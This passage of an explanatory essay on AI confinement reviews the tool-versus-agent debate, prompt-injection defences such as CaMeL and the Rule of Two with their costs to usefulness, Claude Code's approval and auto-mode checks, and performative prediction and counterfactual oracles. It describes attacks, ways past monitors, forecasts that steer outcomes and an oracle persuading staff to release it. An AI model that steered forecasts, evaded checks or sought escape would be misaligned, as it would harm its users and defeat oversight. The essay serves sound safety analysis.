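Many of these values are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of them. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045, Agent World's GDP was about 3.6 times larger on average. Tool World was slightly ahead in about 2% of runs, where the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

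The average ratio of 3.6 is a poor guide to a typical run because a minority of runs with explosive growth pull it up. Median growth was 4.6% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. At those rates, Agent World would be about 1.65 times as large as Tool World after 20 years. The size of the gap depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support, and Sytsma had no direct evidence for that number.

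The model's design guarantees much of the difference. Sytsma acknowledges that the model is built so that human population limits Tool World. Tools there also cannot directly help a nurse or a builder get more done. They raise output only by speeding up research, and they never quite double what a researcher can do. Under those limits, AI adds just 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. The two economies also differ in generality as well as autonomy, since Tool World has specialised systems and Agent World has general ones. Neither economy includes Karnofsky's proposal, a general system that only gives advice.

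Sytsma assumes that the agents in Agent World are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without mass unemployment or a political backlash, and therefore presents the results as an upper bound. Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for its slower growth until 2045. The exact figure depends on how much society dislikes risk. Sytsma calls this a relatively modest threshold, given that the danger might include human extinction.

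In the median run, allowing agents to start multiplying a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. No single developer would collect all of that. The model contains no rival firms or countries, so it can suggest the size of the gain but not how competitors would behave. The results also offer little support for a compromise, since economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of researchers grew only slightly faster than Tool World, and by far the largest gains came where agents made up more than 90%.

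### Reasons to stop short of agents

Drexler, who had proposed the sealed laboratory in the 1980s, later questioned whether advanced AI would need to resemble a single mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described general intelligence as a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded job. Some would develop new services. At the drug company, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and a third plan how to make them. Together they could do what people expect of a superintelligence, though no service would have a goal beyond its own job. Drexler expected such services to beat general-purpose agents commercially, even given the advantages agents gain from being able to act.

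That is a good reason to doubt that a company needs one system with open-ended ambitions, but a weaker reason to expect narrow outputs. A service that arranges a clinical trial has to take many steps towards a goal, which makes it an agent even if it stops once the trial is arranged. When services pass work to each other, they also affect the world through channels that people may never read. Drexler did not dismiss the dangers of agents either. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later statement that their importance is "assumed, not debated", and adds that anyone who could build a safe general AI could probably build an unsafe agent by the same methods.

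The history of language models raises a doubt about Gwern's claim that agents learn better. These models became remarkably general mainly by predicting text that people had already written, without choosing the text or running experiments. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion of the 2012 debate from a time when chatbots were the leading systems, one contributor thought both sides were "fairly wrong", because AI had turned out far more general than Karnofsky's side expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". The contributor was surprised that so much ability had come without agency, but still thought agents would probably follow.

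The success of prediction shows that a very capable adviser doesn't need a history of acting in the world, but acting can still improve one. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to further train models that learnt from fixed collections of text, especially on mathematics and programming. The models improved greatly at both and learnt to spend longer on harder questions, one of the gains Gwern had described. Human writing is also full of people pursuing goals, and Gwern noted that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate agents even though it had only learnt to predict text. A developer with a good predictor therefore already has much of what an agent needs.

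Companies can be liable for an AI's advice as well as its actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. If courts generally take that view, a company gains less legal protection by leaving the final action to the customer, and liability might do less to discourage companies from selling agents.

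Regulators can also restrict automated systems without requiring a person to approve each decision. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern considered such accidents unsurprising in a business that cannot have many people involved in each trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million for inadequate safeguards, but the commission's rules call for automatic checks on orders and let machines do the trading. In medicine, the law already reserves many decisions for licensed people, so regulation may well keep AI as an adviser for longer.

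### From chatbots to agents

At first, commercial AI looked much as Karnofsky had expected. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Three years later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search".

In January 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had crossed an invisible line that made much harder coding problems solvable. By September, Willison was calling 2026 the year that programming with agents "really took off" at OpenAI, as it had nearly everywhere else.

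OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how its own researchers use agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) put the highest spending at $23,000 a day.

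At the median rate, a researcher would use $600,000 worth of AI in 250 working days, although OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models. The researchers could have used the same models as tools, asking for code and running it themselves. Instead, they let agents do much of the work. This supports Gwern's commercial argument, at least for programming, where a computer can run a test in seconds and human review quickly becomes the slowest step.

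People still have plenty to do, and OpenAI described them as "still central to AI development". Unaided agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, even though researchers presumably give them tasks they think an agent can manage. This fits Yudkowsky's exception for work that machines cannot yet do. But the success rate doubled in seven months, so the exception is shrinking quickly.

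Rivalry, which Vinge expected to favour the more dangerous machines, explains only part of this change. Even a company without competitors would build agents if customers paid more for finished work than for advice. If developers agreed to slow down, they would have less fear of falling behind, but customers would still want finished work. Both motives may be present at OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September the company described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules.

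### Microsoft's promise of control

In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the 37-page document was meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the division, called it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

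The Code accepts that control will sometimes leave customers' tasks unfinished, but Microsoft is not proposing to go back to tools. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, published the same week, Suleyman (2026) described AI systems as "designed to follow instructions, and accomplish goals set by humans". A system that works toward a goal over many steps is an agent, even if it does so obediently.

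The rule about shutdown matters mainly for systems that act, since an adviser that only printed its answers would hardly need an emergency stop. Microsoft's approach resembles that of a company that lets its accountant make payments because the job requires it, but protects itself with spending limits, records and a second signature.

Microsoft's programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, shows how the access given to AI has grown. When it appeared in 2021, it suggested the next few lines of code, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. Microsoft AI now advertises MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a "lightweight, agentic model" built into Copilot and into Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Such coding agents can edit files, run a program and try again when a test fails. Selling one is consistent with the Code, which allows agents as long as people can control them. But Microsoft now has a much wider range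 of outputs to supervise than it did in 2021.

The Code also has a commercial weakness. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Code covers Microsoft's own models but not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. If a Microsoft model gives up on a task because of the rules, the customer may be able to give the same task to a competitor's model without leaving Microsoft's platform.

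Suleyman has called for the leading developers to coordinate on safety. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Disclosure might make it easier to agree on common limits, but by itself it would not stop customers from choosing whichever model finishes the job. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it to train its models, so nobody knows how many tasks the models will fail under the final version, or how many customers will tolerate those failures.

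## What it costs to close a working agent's channels

Developers can measure how much restricting an agent's outputs reduces its usefulness by counting the tasks it still completes, at least for agents that handle email, files, code and web pages. The usual reason for such restrictions is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads, such as an email from a stranger, as an instruction. The attacker is an outsider, and the agent may have no aims of its own. Some protections against prompt injection would do nothing to stop an agent that did.

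### Three abilities that are dangerous together

The danger depends on what else the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, because the agent then has nothing private to leak, never reads the attacker's instructions, or cannot send the data out. Willison advised users to avoid the combination because language models cannot reliably tell their owner's instructions from other people's.

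Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers making a payment or deleting a file as well as sending a message.

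Suppose a supplier emails the drug company an invoice for reagents, and an agent has to check it against the purchase order and reply with a payment date or a query. The job uses all three abilities. If the company let the agent read email only from approved senders, a new supplier's invoice would have to wait for a person. If the company removed the agent's access to private data, the agent could read the invoice but not the purchase order, so it could do little more than acknowledge receipt. Without permission to send, the agent could compare the two documents and draft a reply, but it would again be only a tool for the employee who had to read the draft and send it.

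The last restriction probably reduces the agent's usefulness least, because most of the work is checking. A milder version lets the agent reply to known suppliers without approval and asks for it only when the address is new. Willison likewise thinks that, of the three abilities, sending data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026 that uses fixed rules to limit network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that it involves "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" and is meant for people at unusual risk. Most users therefore keep the wider channels.

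Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve anything. It also allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a job. For example, an agent could search the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files. That would work for a research report but not for the invoice, because the reply has to come last.

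### Planning before reading

A more ambitious solution keeps all three abilities but controls how information moves between them. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a system of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explained how it works. Applied to the invoice, the steps would be roughly these:

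1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice and the purchase order, compares the amounts and sends a reply.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time. When a line requires somebody to read the invoice, the software passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and must return a particular kind of answer, such as an amount or an email address.
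3. The planning model never sees that answer. The program handles it as a named value, much as a spreadsheet formula can use a cell without its author knowing what the cell will contain.
4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may see it, and passes the labels on to anything calculated from that value.
5. Before sending the reply, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. If the address came from the invoice and is not one the company trusts, it asks the employee.

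Steps 1 to 3 follow a design Willison proposed in 2023. That design stops an invoice from adding a new action to the plan, but the second model might still return the wrong address, and the original design would then have sent the reply there. The labels in steps 4 and 5 address that weakness. They also make CaMeL more selective than an ordinary sandbox, which allows or forbids a whole type of connection. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible email full of confidential data.

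But somebody must write and maintain the rules, and the planner has to decide what to do before it has seen anything. If the invoice is behind a login page that requires a code from a second email, a plan that didn't allow for this will fail.

Measurements of how much closing channels reduces an agent's performance vary widely. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.1 completed 98.4% of its tasks without protection and 77.0% with the CaMeL defense. CaMeL does worse with a weaker model as the planner. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and personal tasks, but completed only 30% of the tasks. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also slow, averaging 105 and 165 seconds per task with two different models, compared with 14 and 11 seconds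 without protection.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argued that AgentDojo makes defences of this kind look better than they are, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change. In one, a bank will not release a payment until the agent fetches a code from the owner's inbox. With no defence in place and no attacks, three commercial models completed 52% to 60% of these tasks, but with CaMeL, none of the models they tried completed any.

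That zero follows almost directly from the choice of tasks, since Li and colleagues selected for what a fixed plan handles worst. It shows that a fixed plan can't do some tasks, but not how common such tasks are. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) thought it "very unlikely" that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data, so they expected little loss in most cases. The two groups disagree about what people will ask of an assistant. Researchers invented the tasks in both test sets, so neither set can show how much ordinary office work needs a change of plan.

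Replanning may also be less necessary than it looks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner still cannot see the screen, so it tries to write a response in advance to everything that might appear there, including cookie notices and failed clicks. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The second figure is useful only if something can identify the successful attempt.

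The planner accounted for most of the difference between good and bad results, which suggests that better models will reduce the loss. But Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules about data, because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to check. Their figures therefore measure the loss from only part of the protection.

### What other designs give up

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compared. All six are meant to ensure that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger a harmful action. To see how this limits an agent, the researchers considered an assistant that finds and sorts files on somebody's computer. With full control of the machine, it could in principle do any such job, but it might also delete many files by mistake.

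Developers could limit the assistant to a fixed list of commands and never show it the results. No text in a file could then influence it, but it would also lose most of its ability to find files from a vague description, which is the reason for using a language model. If it instead committed to a plan before reading anything, it would struggle whenever the second step depended on the result of the first. A third arrangement gives each file to a separate copy of the model that may answer only yes or no to a question such as whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file would end up in the wrong folder. This works well for sorting files, but not for jobs that require comparing several of them.

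The fourth design is Willison's pair of models, and the fifth, which CaMeL uses, has the agent write a program. The sixth deletes the user's request before the system composes its reply, so that a customer cannot, for example, talk a sales chatbot into a discount. The reply presumably also loses any useful detail in the customer's wording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees with current language models, and recommended building agents for particular jobs. Drexler similarly proposed AI services with bounded jobs, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend them for security.

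### Cheaper protection

Several defences from 2026 reduce an agent's performance much less. One approach trains the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. In *PIPETTE* (2026), a model trained this way completed 92.8% of its tasks, down from 93.8%. In *Heads of Security* (2026), two trained defences improved on the original model, but a third left it unable to use its tools, so it completed almost nothing. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense* describes software that monitors an agent from outside and cuts off a single suspicious process or connection. The agent detects the failure and usually finds another way to finish, so the average loss across four models was only 0.7 percentage points.

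*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) combines fixed rules with human approval for doubtful actions. Without attacks, its agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks, but they asked a person for help 0.3 to 0.6 times per task. At that rate, an agent handling a hundred invoices a day would interrupt someone 30 to 60 times. The restrictions reduce task completion only slightly because staff take on part of the work.

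The loss of usefulness is therefore shrinking for some protections but not others. Making prompt injection less likely to succeed now reduces an agent's usefulness very little. Fixing the plan in advance still reduces it greatly for open-ended work. *ActGuard* (September 2026) found that CaMeL still completed none of the AgentDyn tasks under attack with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which completed 35% without CaMeL. Li and colleagues tested a compromise called DRIFT, which makes a plan but lets a checker approve departures from it. DRIFT completed 30% to 37% of AgentDyn tasks with the three commercial models.

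The results that show a large loss of usefulness matter more to the argument about confinement. A model trained to ignore instructions from strangers can still send any email, so its owner is relying on its judgement rather than restricting its outputs. CaMeL does restrict them, and the agent loses the most usefulness on tasks where it would otherwise have used what it read to decide what to do next.

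### How often people say no

Requiring human approval in principle limits an agent's outputs to what the approver allows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask permission for every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, had put the figure at 93%.

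A high approval rate might only mean that most requests are harmless. To find out, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace the requests with an automatic check. But neither of these easily explains the decline during a session, which is what one would expect if people grew tired of clicking.

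Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections are probably about quality, not safety, but they show that users read the plans and object when a question is worth their attention. Asking people to approve a few large decisions may work better than asking them to approve hundreds of small ones, though a person who has approved a plan may not notice if the agent later departs from it.

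Many users had already widened the channel. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. With constant requests, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away" (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). This is direct evidence that output channels tend to widen, and the motive was convenience more than rivalry.

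In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default. A second AI system now reviews risky actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user did not authorise. It stopped 89% of the commands from the experiment. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. But later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he says works 80% of the time. In the March tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

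### An agent with aims of its own

Those 52 cases involved no attacker. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions planted by an outsider, or it pursues a goal of its own. In March, the company said it did not see the last of these in practice, though it tests every model for it.

Defences against outsiders work poorly when the risk comes from the agent's own aims. Under the Rule of Two, a company can make an agent safer by keeping strangers' email away from it, but this would not restrain an agent whose aims came from its training. CaMeL protects the planning model from everybody else and relies on that model being honest. Its rules about who may receive which data would still apply to a planner with its own aims, but that planner would write the program, choose the questions for the second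 model and decide what to leave out. Restricting the planner as well would presumably reduce the agent's usefulness by more than the figures above, since planning is much of what makes an agent useful.

Anthropic's check is more promising here because it evaluates the action regardless of the reason for it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a harmful action. It would catch an agent that tried to delete a company's records, but it would have more trouble with one that did its job using ordinary commands and made a slightly worse choice whenever that suited its own aims.

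### Networks cut off from the internet

Some governments go further and run AI models on networks with no connection to the internet. In 2024, Microsoft set up GPT-4 on such a network for American intelligence agencies. An isolated model cannot search the web, and staff have to bring in new documents and software updates. Agencies evidently accept these limits to keep secrets from leaking, but they publish little about how well the systems work, so the loss of usefulness is hard to compare with the figures for email agents.

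This isolation removes the third of Willison's abilities, sending data out. The model still has private data, and it may still read untrusted text, since intelligence agencies collect documents from people who want to mislead them. A planted instruction could not make the model send a secret to a foreign server, but it could change a summary. OpenAI similarly warns that Lockdown Mode does not stop hostile text from affecting an answer's accuracy.

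The model's answer still reaches an analyst, whose report may reach a minister. A model with aims of its own could use that route even if the building had no internet connection. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That classification is reasonable for an assistant that sorts email, but misinformation could do more harm in an intelligence agency, whose main product is advice.

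## Predictions that change their own outcome, and answers scored unread

An AI adviser on an isolated network can still change the events it predicts. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default. The bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the larger payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which change the outcomes they predict because people react to them. A traffic forecast also changes the outcome when drivers avoid the jam it predicts.

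Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether anyone can correctly forecast something that reacts to forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists as long as people's reactions don't jump when the forecast changes slightly. But there may be several correct forecasts, and a forecaster may score better with an incorrect one. Even an oracle rewarded only for accuracy could therefore gain by steering people.

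### How accuracy can reward a false forecast

Machine learning usually judges a model on data from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replaced this with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of a model with settings *θ*. They called the model's average error on that distribution its performative risk:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* ~ *D*(*θ*)

Here *Z* is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ measures the error. Because *θ* appears twice, changing the model can lower the risk by improving the predictions or by making the world easier to predict. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from its own deployment.

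A biased coin shows the difference. Let *p* be the announced chance of heads and *q* the true chance once people have heard the announcement. The expected squared error is then

(*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the forecaster's inaccuracy. The second is uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster would face, and it shrinks as *q* approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75% produces a true chance of 75%, so it is stable. But a forecast of 83%, which produces a true chance of only 77%, has a lower expected error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the coin becomes predictable enough to outweigh the inaccuracy of almost seven points. In general, if *μ* is the coin's own bias toward heads, measured from one half, and *ε* is the strength of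 the reaction, the stable forecast exceeds one half by *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal one by *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*).

The stakes are higher in an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

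*q* = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once readers have seen them. Under this formula, however, forecasting that a run is certain gives the lowest expected squared error. That forecast raises the true chance of a run to about 95% and has an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. An AI that chose its forecasts to minimise this error would bring down a bank that had a 90% chance of surviving. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) argues more generally that choosing a rule only for accuracy leaves out whether the outcomes it produces are good.

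Ordinary training on past data doesn't directly reward a system for making predictions that bring about their own outcome, because a prediction cannot change the past. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways the behaviour might still arise. A system might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Competition might select models by their results after release. A model trained on history might generalise badly once it can affect events, or developers might adopt a training method that does not rely on gradual adjustment. Selection requires no ingenuity from the machine, since a company that keeps whichever forecasting model had the best record last year may be keeping the one whose forecasts happened to make themselves true.

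### Attempts to repair the score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. It is proper if forecasters expect the highest reward when they report what they believe, as with squared error counted as a penalty. That guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a forecast is self-consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule rewards some other forecast more in some situations, even where only one self-consistent forecast exists. Under fairly mild conditions on how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

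For yes-or-no questions, they found that if designers know a limit on how strongly the world can react to a forecast, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the remaining dishonesty arbitrarily small. But the rule has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, like paying a forecaster millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. It also favours one of the extremes when several forecasts would come true. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10, which is substantial for probabilities.

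Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified epidemic as an example. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a surge exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the surge. No single forecast can be right, since a high one prevents the surge and a low one lets it happen. But separate forecasts of what would happen with distancing and without it can both be right.

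However, conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for manipulation, because nobody can check the forecast for the option that people reject. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, send everybody down Route B, and get a good score for forecasting Route B accurately. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent such manipulation in general. One of their remedies rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, which requires someone to specify what counts as a good outcome. The other estimates the unavoidable part of the error, *q*(1 − *q*) in the coin example, and leaves it out of the forecaster's score. That estimate needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, so it suits daily traffic better than a clinical trial that is run only once.

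Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other, rewarding each for its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering everybody onto Route B, because the outcome becomes easier for its rivals to predict too. Hudson proved that no other scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove the incentive to steer while letting the decision maker reliably take the best action. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way did not learn to steer, and the same training reduced steering in models that had already learnt it. The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, which real predictors would not.

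Developers can also change the training instead of the score. They improve the forecast as if the world's reaction were fixed, release it, collect new data and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this retraining settles on a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the world doesn't react too strongly. Oesterheld and colleagues saw an advantage for safety, since the choice among self-consistent forecasts then depends on accidents such as the starting point instead of on the score. But such accidents can also do harm. In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 55% ends at 10%, while retraining from 65% ends at 90%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) found that forecasts can match the resulting outcomes perfectly and still explain none of the variation among them.

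### An oracle with no reward for answers that people read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoided the problem by rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads. They began from a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it would get the greatest possible reward by escaping, and at least one of the answers it could give would lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle in that position would give that answer. Their alternative, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

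1. Staff ask for the value of some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives an answer *o*.
3. A chance mechanism decides whether an "erasure", *E*, takes place. Erasures are rare.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do the staff read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic judge stores it, waits until a source chosen in advance gives the true value of *F*, and rewards the oracle with a proper score, *S*(*F*, *o*).

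The reward is therefore

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. With squared error as the penalty, *S*(*F*, *o*) = −(*F* − *o*)², and the oracle's expected reward is

E[*R*] = −P(*E*) × [(*o* − E[*F* | *E*])² + Var(*F* | *E*)]

As in the coin example, the error has one part for inaccuracy and another for unavoidable uncertainty. Here the answer cannot change the second part, because an unread answer has no effect on *F*. The oracle therefore scores best by setting *o* equal to E[*F* | *E*], the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. The probability of an erasure multiplies the whole expression, so making erasures rarer doesn't change the best answer. A message that would persuade the staff to release the oracle brings it no reward either, because they read the message only after the oracle has received its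 final reward of zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a company that would make a profit of 6 if the oracle announced nothing. Once investors and customers hear a forecast, the profit becomes 0.7 times the original 6, plus 0.6 times the forecast. A forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would choose the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, which produces a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, which is 1.8 too low once published, but it has no incentive to push the profit in either direction.

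They also trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies with unannounced profits from 0 to 25. The network learnt only from erasures. Its error fell to zero on unread answers but not on published ones, because each company's profit after an announcement was 1.3 times the forecast. The experiment confirms that ordinary learning can find the counterfactual answer. It did not test safety, since a network that can only output a profit figure for a fictional company has nobody to manipulate.

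The design does not limit the length of an answer, and staff can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. The other oracle in the same paper can only choose from a short list of permitted answers.

### The conditions it needs

The judge must be able to check an erased answer without human help, even though nobody has acted on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody will test the treatment after an erasure. The drug company could ask how toxic a compound will prove in a test it has already scheduled, because the test will go ahead whether or not anybody reads the forecast. Asking for ten new molecules would be harder, because after an erasure a machine would have to make and test molecules that no person had seen, which would give the oracle a direct channel into the laboratory.

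Learning may also be slow. If one question in a hundred ends in an erasure and the oracle needs a thousand scored answers, staff must ask 100,000 questions. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but waste more answers. Scoring can also be slow, since a forecast about a clinical trial might not be scored for years.

The guarantee holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the judge, which reads the answers that people don't. A short program that compares two numbers has little to exploit, but a judge that had to interpret several pages of prose would be much easier to fool. The source of the true value and the mechanism that decides on erasures also need protection, since the reward depends on both.

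Staff also must not put the question to a second oracle after an erasure. Suppose the company's staff would do so, and the second oracle would answer 6. The profit would then be 7.8, so the first oracle would predict 7.8 instead of 6. When the first oracle's answer isn't erased, people would read it and the profit would rise to 8.88. Staff need a prediction that assumes nobody reads either oracle's answer. A rule against asking again is hard to enforce when any employee can try a public chatbot.

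The method also assumes that the oracle pursues reward within a single question, as Armstrong and O'Rourke modelled it. If training had left it with an aim in the outside world, a reward of zero would not deter it. Most of its answers would reach readers, and it could accept a poor score on the few that didn't. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such aims from forming by training a predictor without any signal from the consequences of its answers.

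Random erasures would give the drug company some protection even here. If the oracle cannot tell which answers will go unread, the judge's scores for those answers are a fair sample of the oracle's accuracy. The company could also compare what happened after read and unread answers, which would give it the comparison group it otherwise lacks for detecting biased advice. This would probably expose a consistent bias, but it would be much less likely to catch a single dishonest answer among a thousand honest ones.

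### Forecasting a world without the forecast

Heitzig (2026) objected in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". Anyone who has read the answer knows that its assumption is false. How much this matters depends on the question. Publishing a forecast will not change the weather and should hardly change how toxic a compound is. But publishing a forecast of the company's profit makes that profit 30% higher than the forecast.

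A warning should describe what would happen if nobody read it. In the epidemic example, a counterfactual oracle would predict a surge, because a government that hadn't read the forecast would do nothing. The real government would read it, impose distancing and prevent the surge. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have no correct answer to give there, and in cases like the bank run it would have a reason to cause the disaster.

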